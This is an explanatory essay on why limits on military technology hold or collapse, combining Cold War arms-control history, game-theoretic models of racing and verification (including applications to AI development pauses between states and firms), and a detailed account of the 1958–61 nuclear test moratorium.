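# National security priority and the collapse of technological restraint

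## Restraint on military technologies: the terms and the question

Technological restraint is a deliberate limit on developing, testing, holding or using a technology that a state or company could otherwise pursue. Two Cold War cases had opposite results. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty, but the halt ended in under three years, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without a Soviet promise in return, and that decision still stands. Both limits applied to weapons that had supporters in the armed forces, and both were adopted during the same rivalry. Why did one end and the other last? The question is hardest where a government believes that its national security depends on the technology.

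Restraint is more common than one would expect from its famous failures. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, or "death dust". Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built get far less attention than those that exist.

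Some projects on the list should not count as restraint, though, because governments canceled them over cost, bureaucratic infighting or a belief that they would not work. Maas attributes only a few cases to real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

### Forms of restraint and the ways they end

| Form | What it is | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
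| Moratorium | A temporary halt, often without a treaty | Any party, at will | Nuclear testing, 1958–61 |
| Unilateral renunciation | One state gives up a whole class of weapon | The same state, by a new decision | US biological weapons, 1969 |
| Treaty ban or cap | Two or more states bind themselves to give up or limit a weapon | Each party, under the treaty's exit terms | US and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |
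| Limit on use | States may have the means but may not employ them for certain purposes | Each party, under the treaty's exit terms | Weather modification as a weapon, 1977 |
| Company policy | A developer's own rule on what it will build or what customers may do | The company | A rule against using a product in weapons |

Limits also end in different ways, which differ largely in how much warning the other side gets. A limit lapses when its term runs out or a party withdraws as the terms allow. For example, the United States gave formal notice under President George W. Bush and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, a US–Soviet cap on defenses against long-range missiles. An open break occurs when a party stops complying and doesn't hide it. Russia's suspension of New START, a treaty capping US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, is an example. President Vladimir Putin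 announced the suspension in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024), when the treaty had three years left to run.

Secret violation gives no warning. By US accounts, Russia tested and then deployed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty forbade, and at first would not admit that the missile existed. In *Why Arms Control?* (2020), Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, compares this with the US exit from the ABM Treaty. He regrets that exit but thinks the notice reduced the shock in Moscow, whereas covert Russian violations account for much of the distrust in Washington. Wolfsthal would lengthen notice periods to a year or more, from the usual three to six months, to make breakout less effective. Breakout means leaving or secretly violating a limit to gain an advantage before others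 can respond.

### The security dilemma and national security priority

When a state arms to protect itself, other states feel less safe and arm in response. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about the German fleet, but Jervis adds that the British often overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany. No higher authority could enforce a promise between the two governments,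 and neither government could bind its successors.

The dilemma worsens when a government makes a capability a national security priority. Officials then see the capability as necessary to avoid defeat or coercion, so they give less weight to its expense, to accidents and damage to health, and to the arms race that may follow. Early in the Cold War, according to Carnegie Endowment research, both superpowers regarded keeping up with the other's arsenal as "the highest national priority".

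Such a priority is a judgment, and officials facing the same rival can disagree about it. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered that if the Russians got "the super" first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Jervis argues more generally that governments act on how vulnerable they feel. Those that value security above all else react to slight threats and demand large arsenals.

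The discounting can go so far that restraint is not considered as an option. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared three outcomes of a railway race with Russia near the Persian–Afghan border: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It omitted the case in which neither builds.

### Arms control, verification and dual use

Arms control is an agreement between rivals that limits weapons or military activity. The most widely used formulation comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, which held that enemies preparing to fight still share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) compares this formulation with competing ones that have been forgotten. At about the same time as Schelling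 and Halperin, Donald Brennan proposed the more demanding standard that control measures should remove much more danger than they introduce. These definitions all assume two parties. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", so Nixon's 1969 decision was restraint but not arms control.

Verification is how parties to a limit check that the others are keeping to it. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical expert's figure. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground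 tests.

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector who finds one learns little about what its owner intends, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

### What rivals gain from limits

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of world output, and ask why states so rarely agree to spend less. If arming mainly improves a state's bargaining position, two rivals could in principle agree to the terms that an arms race would produce without paying for the arms.

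Cost is seldom the only motive for arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) sorts the other motives by what people believe causes war. People who blame military-industrial interests want disarmament and will accept a modest treaty as a first step. Those who blame certain weapons, especially ones that reward striking first, want stability, so they seek to limit those weapons while allowing others that make attack unattractive. Those who blame certain states want advantage, so they seek limits that constrain the rival more. Two rivals can sometimes both find an advantage in the same treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six allowed to Japan, but the United States also agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home.

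Several of these motives lay behind the ABM Treaty. President Lyndon Johnson wanted talks partly to avoid the cost of a race in missile defenses. Under Nixon, Secretary of State William Rogers and the arms control director, Gerard Smith, wanted to ban the defenses because they thought any deployment would upset the strategic balance. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to yield a far better system than the Soviets could build and wanted a dozen sites.

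In August 1969, the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the rest. They came to support a low ceiling, which would at least hold the Soviets to the level that American politics allowed. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they tried to reopen the terms by asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. The treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one.

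Laird's camp won an exit clause that a party could use if its "supreme interests" were at stake, and freedom to continue research short of testing. Smith's camp could regard the treaty as permanent, while Laird's saw it as a way to hold off Soviet deployments until American technology and Congress were ready. Maurer argues that this difference in time horizons made the compromise possible. It also made the treaty vulnerable, because some who accepted it hoped from the start that it would be temporary.

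### The case against arms control between adversaries

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former US deputy under secretary of defense for policy, doubts that adversaries can reach limits worth having. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, which is what it means by "stability", while China and Russia are building up their militaries to replace that order. A limit that secured stability in the American sense would defeat that purpose, so in his view they will refuse it or cheat on it.

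Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach a treaty with Britain or France but has no use for one. Trachtenberg's historical evidence is the long list of Soviet and Russian violations, along with the ABM Treaty. American officials expected the treaty to dissuade Moscow from building large offensive forces, but the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons aimed at US forces came after it.

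The build-up is fair evidence against the hopes that Americans attached to the treaty. It is weaker evidence that adversaries cannot limit arms, because the treaty capped defenses, and that cap lasted three decades despite a dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. At least on the American side, some of the officials who shaped the cap privately pressed for an advantage. The two governments' opposed aims narrowed what they could agree on, but some agreement was still possible.

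Wolfsthal replies that good agreements assume cheating will happen. Verification let the United States detect violations in time to respond, and kept Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through them. But Wolfsthal concedes much of the sceptics' premise, arguing that agreements lasted from 1972 to the mid-2000s because both governments wanted neither side to have a reason to use nuclear weapons first. In Wolfsthal's view, fading confidence in that shared goal has damaged arms control as much as any other single factor.

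A rival's aims are hard to infer from its weapons. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Khrushchev apparently sent missiles to Cuba partly to put pressure on the West over Berlin. That looks offensive, but his concern with Berlin came largely from a wish to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive. Trachtenberg does have evidence beyond build-ups, including Putin's own talk of an "irreconcilable struggle" over the world order. Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would be satisfied with safety but cannot achieve it because of technology, shifting power or their own demands for security. Someone can therefore expect a particular agreement to fail without believing that either party is an aggressor.

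### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation for why some limits last is military utility: governments give up weapons that add little to what their armed forces can already do and keep the rest. This explanation can become circular. Maas warns that once a state has dropped a weapon, observers tend to assume it was never viable, and every surviving limit then looks like proof that nobody wanted the weapon. A fair test needs evidence of how useful officials thought the weapon was before they decided whether to give it up.

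Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring as the most important factor. With enough of it, they argue, a state would catch cheating at once and respond, so it would not matter whether its rival was trustworthy or aggressive. This directly challenges Trachtenberg. They attribute the failure of agreements to a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. Biological weapons do not fit this account well. The United States gave them up without any right to inspect Soviet laboratories, and the international ban that followed still has no standing verification system. But the American decision was unilateral, and Coe and Vaynman's model describes bargains.

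If trust matters most, limits should last while each government believes the other can accept the status quo, and weaken as that belief fades. Wolfsthal's account of US–Russian relations since the mid-2000s roughly fits this pattern.

Domestic politics can help or hinder arms control. Jervis expected cooperation to be especially hard where a military-industrial complex presses for arms, and easier where other domestic needs compete for the money. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that political upheaval can create openings for arms control. When a new leader or social unrest makes a rival's course uncertain, states that had relied on informal understandings may hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, and states that had expected deception may risk one with intensive verification. Coe and Vaynman gave domestic opposition a smaller role, arguing that hawks can block agreements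 mainly because the trade-off rules out the inspections that would satisfy them.

Moral norms are the hardest of these influences to isolate. Disarmament movements have had wide public appeal since the late nineteenth century, but a government can easily condemn a weapon as abhorrent once it has judged the weapon useless. The informative cases are those in which the armed forces wanted a weapon despite a norm against it.

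Artificial intelligence has revived these disputes. The United States and China are competing over the most capable models, and in 2026 leading developers called for a slowdown. Daley and others are working out how the two governments might monitor the chips and processing capacity used to train such systems. Daley cautions that even an agreement limited to mutual warning assumes that neither side expects a lead to be lasting and decisive, because a state that was ahead and did expect this would have little reason to take part.

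## How fear of a rival's lead makes restraint unstable: a simple model

A government that restrains a technology gives up the chance of a lead, and it may fall behind if its rival does not show restraint too. The hope of a lead and the fear of falling behind are separate reasons to race, with different remedies. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to examine them one at a time.

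### A single choice

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain a technology or race to develop it, and neither can see the other's decision first. Each state assigns a number, called a payoff, to every outcome. R is the payoff when both restrain, P when both race, T for a state that races alone, and S for a state that restrains alone.

| One state's payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
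|---|---|---|
| State restrains | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| State races | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the rival restrains, the state gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call any game with this order of payoffs, T > R > P > S, a Prisoner's Dilemma. Promising beforehand to restrain doesn't change the outcome, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

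### Repeated choices and the time to detection

Rivals usually face the choice repeatedly, so a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose each state holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for good. Let k be the number of periods before the other state discovers the cheating. Let d, the discount factor, be the present value of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period from now. A government with d near 1 cares almost as much about the next period as about this one.

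Permanent restraint is worth R/(1−d). A cheat collects T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth [T(1−d^k) + P·d^k]/(1−d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1−d^k) + P·d^k, or, after rearranging:

**d^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)**

The top of the fraction is the cheat's gain in each period before discovery. The bottom is the fall in its payoff once the rival responds. With R = 3 and P = 1, the condition gives these minimum values of d:

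| Payoff from racing alone (T) | Periods before detection (k) | Minimum d |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | about 0.71 |
| 9 | 2 | about 0.87 |

A bigger prize and slower detection compound each other in making restraint harder to sustain. In the first row, restraint can survive even if governments value the next period half as much as the present one, but in the last row they must value it at least 87 percent as much. Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone, however patient it is.

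The same fraction gives the minimum chance of catching a cheat in time that is needed to deter cheating, if a cheat gets P when caught in time and T otherwise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In this section's notation, its illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1, so inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding a secret program before the follower catches up.

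That chance becomes harder to secure as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding compute, the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI models, so a follower that cheats later can catch up in less time. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years in. Inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance, and after month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Gan counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring, and leaves out the danger that inspection will expose military secrets, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's account.

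### When racing alone does not pay

The condition for repeated play leaves out S because it assumes that a state tempted to cheat is sure its rival is complying. Fear of falling behind matters once the state loses that certainty. We can isolate this fear by lowering T to 2, so that each state prefers joint restraint even to a lead and would race only if it suspected that its rival would. Jervis describes this situation with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

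Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoff is then 3p + S(1−p) from restraining and 2p + (1−p) from racing. With S = 0, a state should restrain if p is at least 1/2. With S = −4, p must be at least 5/6. A state that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to restrain would restrain in the first case and race in the second, although it has nothing to gain from a lead in either case.

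Jervis considers the fear of being exploited (a low S in these terms) the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, as though it moved second, instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that one betrayal does the victim little harm and gains the cheat little compared with continued cooperation.

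### What raises and lowers the payoffs

T depends on how large a lead would be, how long it would last and whether a government could turn it into political or military gains. S depends on how badly a state would fare while its rival was ahead. P includes the expense of an arms race and the added danger of war or accidents, while R includes the benefit of avoiding both. The delay k covers the time needed to detect a breach and respond to it, because a state that learns of cheating but cannot restart its own program is still behind.

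The discount factor reflects both a state's patience and the chance that there will be another round. If the first state to succeed can end the competition, there may be no later round in which to punish it for defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the first defector's chance of winning the race that follows a broken AI agreement at about even if the other side detects the breach quickly. Its chance could be much higher if it builds a substantial lead first.

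Making a technology a national security priority tends to both raise T and lower S, because officials now see the technology as necessary to avoid defeat. In the examples above, T rises from 5 to 9 and S falls from 0 to −4. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this change with a formula in which a state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If a racing state has capability 1 and a pausing state has 0, a state that pauses alone has a security of −ψ, which worsens as the rivalry intensifies. The formula has no term for accidents, so it describes a government that no longer takes them into account.

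Declaring a lead to be a vital priority also gives the rival reason to lower its estimate of p. Jervis instead advises a state seeking cooperation to understate both what it could gain by exploiting its rival and what it would lose if exploited, and to stress the gains from restraint.

### Offense, defense and whether they can be told apart

Military technology also affects these payoffs. Jervis says that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates the question of whether a dollar spent on defense can offset more than a dollar of the rival's spending on offense, which mainly affects arms races, from the question of whether it is better to strike first or wait with existing forces, which matters most in a crisis. When defense is strong, S is higher because a state that falls behind can still protect itself,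 and T is lower because a lead is harder to exploit.

Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter as much as the balance itself. Bismarck's short, decisive wars led European governments to expect that the next war would also favor the attacker. So before 1914 they recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military spending, and felt pressure to move first once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the governments had foreseen this, Jervis argues, each could have sent its troops to its own trenches without giving the others more reason to attack.

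Jervis's other variable is whether weapons that protect a state differ from those that let it attack. If they do, a state that only wants safety can show it by what it buys, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. Combining the two variables produces four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous; Europe before 1914 came close | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe; closest to most of history |
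| **Offense and defense can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that tanks and aircraft can serve both purposes, but points out that a line of forts cannot be used to invade another country.

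Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual labels of offensive and defensive. A defense that protected cities would count as offensive, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines would count as defensive if they were too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not easily destroy the other side's submarines. Each government could then add them without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. AI is harder to classify because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or attack someone else's systems. Possessing such a model therefore reveals little about intent.

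### How a race erodes safety

The two-state game treats racing as a single option, but developers can race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

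If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the expected loss balance at s = µ/(en), capped at full safety. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises, and improves as capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

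If every team knows every capability, the strongest team looks at its lead over the second strongest, Δ, and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to full safety. A close rival therefore makes the winner reckless. In the intermediate case, teams know only their own capability, and the weak ones take the risks. With µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
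|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know something, but the other comparisons have exceptions. Sharing all information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability when capability and enmity matter little. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win.

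Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify the finding on information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Neither result is a case against monitoring an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and have no agreement to enforce, whereas in repeated play, a state needs information about a breach to respond to it.

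### When an unsafe technology also harms the winner

A technology is less attractive if it might ruin whoever develops it. Suppose that T, the value of racing alone, is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 after a disaster. A 40 percent chance of disaster lowers the expected value of T to 3, the same as joint restraint. If a government values success at 9, the chance of disaster must reach two-thirds to lower the expected value to 3. By raising the value of success, security priority can therefore cancel the restraining effect of a danger that officials fully acknowledge.

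*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race toward AI far more capable than humans. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments judge the catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they judge it less severe, the result can be a mutual race, a Stag Hunt in which both want a pause but distrust each other, or a pause by the leader while the laggard races. A mutual race is most likely when the two are nearly level. The outcome also depends on how hostile the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately adversarial laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

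*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities can outrun steadily improving safety, exposing both to disaster. The firms can race or choose pacing, the term AI developers used in 2026 for deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can persist, and pacing may depend on how quickly each firm can see the other's progress. If the risk is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing by both is no longer stable. The model is about profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

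However, greater danger does not always make restraint more stable. When Gan assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race that begins at the start of the pause, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart. Its threat to respond is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. P has fallen below S, which turns the game into Chicken, in which a state that expects its rival to race does better to give way. Shared danger supports restraint when it makes racing alone unattractive, but if it only makes a two-sided race worse than giving way, the state willing to move first benefits. In Gan's example, safety research during the pause makes the threat credible again after about six months.

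### Where the models fall short

These games treat each state as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs. But a president, a defense ministry and a legislature may value the same lead differently, and a leader near the end of a term may care less about later rounds than the state does. The games also reduce restraint to a single payoff, R, although rivals must first agree on what each will give up. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that seeming eager for arms control invites a rival to demand concessions on other disputes. Both governments may therefore hold out for better terms even if they would rather accept a limit than race.

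The model also assumes permanent punishment, which simplifies the algebra but means one false alarm would end cooperation forever. Actual agreements can survive a violation, as the ABM Treaty did in the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

The payoffs are mostly guesses. Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to national survival and control, and the results are sensitive to such choices. Doubling the assumed cost of monitoring rules out the agreement from the start, while halving it extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 percent risk from surveys of AI researchers, whose opinions may differ from those of the officials who would decide on a pause. The models are therefore more useful for identifying which changes help or harm restraint than for predicting whether a particular limit will last. An analyst who assigns a high T only after a state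 has broken out would also be using the circular reasoning that Maas warns of.

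## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61: how it began, weakened and ended

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified US documents (Burr and Montford 2003). The most notorious was Bravo, a US test in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons, equivalent to 8 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Radioactive debris from the explosion, known as fallout, contaminated about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them.

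The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested US nuclear weapons, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, and senior Pentagon officials argued that testing kept the United States ahead. President Dwight Eisenhower worried about the political damage, and in 1954 he told the National Security Council that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he was reluctant to overrule the AEC and did not do so for four years.

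### How the halt began

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower complained to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the announcement emphasized the promise and downplayed the right to withdraw it. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed a halt, since the United States had better weapons and a halt would preserve its lead. State Department analysts thought at the time that Moscow wanted an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and a reason to refuse Chinese requests for one.

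American officials agreed that they were ahead of the Soviet Union but disagreed about what that meant for a test ban. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States could expect to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958, and that monitors could police a ban on all but small explosions. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, also expected continued testing to narrow the American lead. But he thought a halt would hurt the United States by cutting off research on new designs, unless it came with a working control system and wider disarmament measures.

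That summer scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban. They compared four methods: sampling the air for debris, listening for pressure waves, recording ground motion, and picking up the radio pulse of an explosion. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or how an international body would decide whether a suspicious tremor warranted an on-site inspection.

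The report was favorable enough to satisfy Eisenhower. At a meeting on 18 August Quarles repeated the military objections, while the president's science adviser, James Killian, argued that a pause would favor the side with the lead. Two days later Eisenhower told Strauss that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". On 22 August he offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same, with treaty talks to open in Geneva on 31 October.

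All three countries hurried to test before the deadline, a rush that Eisenhower thought had produced "more testing than thinking". He had already told the AEC to enlarge its summer series in case he announced a pause. The Soviet Union held 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the halt was due to begin. Eisenhower let the last two pass.

### The dispute over underground tests

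An underground explosion may release no debris, so the main evidence is the ground shaking it causes. Earthquakes also shake the ground, and small ones are much more common than large ones, so monitors have to rule out more earthquakes to detect smaller explosions.

The last US series before the halt, Hardtack II, included underground explosions meant to measure this problem. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the threshold for detection was about 20 kilotons, not five. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had also concluded that many more small earthquakes matched an explosion of a given yield than the Geneva experts had believed. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the Soviets would see the reversal as "a breach of faith". The Soviets refused to discuss the new data and insisted on the experts' report.

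The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes on Soviet territory, as Soviet scientists said at the time. The error lasted several years because the Air Force's work was so secret. By July 1962, Vela, a US research program on detecting tests, had shown that there were fewer tremors that could be mistaken for tests than the Americans had feared.

A second problem was theoretical. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that a tester could muffle a blast by setting it off in a very large cavity. A bomb exploded in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong shock. In a big enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a much larger wall and pushes the rock less violently. This effect, called decoupling, could in theory weaken the signal 200-fold, so that a 100-kiloton test would register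 as half a kiloton.

In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, told Eisenhower that to have a real chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons, inspectors would have to investigate every Soviet tremor equal to a half-kiloton blast, about 1,715 a year. That figure rested on the mistaken earthquake data. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

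Few people were sure that anyone could dig such a hole. A 10-kiloton test would need one of about a million cubic meters, equivalent to a sphere some 124 meters across. John McCloy, a banker and former official who advised on disarmament, thought the difficulties almost insurmountable. Khrushchev, who had once worked as a miner, later told him the idea was impossible in practice. But Harold Brown, a weapons scientist advising the US delegation in Geneva, wrote in December 1959 that decoupling was much easier than he and his colleagues had thought.

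Because instruments could not always show whether a test had taken place, the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. At first the Soviets demanded a veto over visits and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at monitoring posts. In spring 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed annual number of visits instead, and the two sides then argued over the number.

| Date | US and British position on inspections a year | Soviet position |
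|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | US officials discuss 100 among themselves | "No large number" needed |
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | About 20 in US discussions | None; each side to rely on its own instruments |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |

Each government's position on inspection also had reasons unrelated to testing. Eisenhower valued inspection partly because it would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society. Khrushchev called it espionage and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position".

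Politicians in Washington disagreed about how reliable a monitoring system had to be. Christian Herter, acting secretary of state while Dulles was ill, said in March 1959 that the president wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty, wanted a system with no gaps. The repeated-game model supports the president's standard.

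### A weakening commitment

In August 1959 the United States extended its one-year halt in testing to the end of December. The Soviet Union replied that it would not test as long as the United States and Britain did not. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests until the parties had solved the problem of underground tests. Eisenhower had proposed something close to this in April 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected it as a deception. The Defense Department pressed to resume testing.

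At a cabinet meeting that December, Vice President Richard Nixon observed that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests just after a goodwill tour and before a summit and a visit to Russia. Eisenhower compromised by declaring that the moratorium would expire on 31 December 1959 and that the United States would then be free to resume testing, but would choose not to for the present. This left the United States with no pledge to refrain from testing, while the Soviet pledge depended on what the Western powers did.

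In October he had also approved nuclear experiments for the following January, each with a yield below one pound of TNT. McDonnell cannot establish whether they were for weapon safety or decoupling research, but judges that they violated at least the spirit of the halt.

The two sides still came close to a treaty. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed to ban every test except underground ones that registered below 4.75 on the seismic scale, equal to about 20 kilotons. Khrushchev accepted on condition that both sides also stop the smaller tests for four or five years, without inspection. Eisenhower agreed to a shorter period, against the advice of the Defense Department and the AEC. He and Khrushchev were to settle its length and the number of inspections under the treaty at a summit in Paris in May.

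France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian Sahara that February and went on testing. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. The talks in Geneva continued with little prospect of success.

John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 promising one more attempt at a treaty. US intelligence reported in April that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would do them too much political damage. The report did little to calm Kennedy's advisers. In May Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote that the military case for testing rested less on what the United States would gain than on a growing risk that the Soviets would test secretly. This was almost purely a fear of falling behind, and the government's own analysts saw little sign that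 the Soviets were testing secretly.

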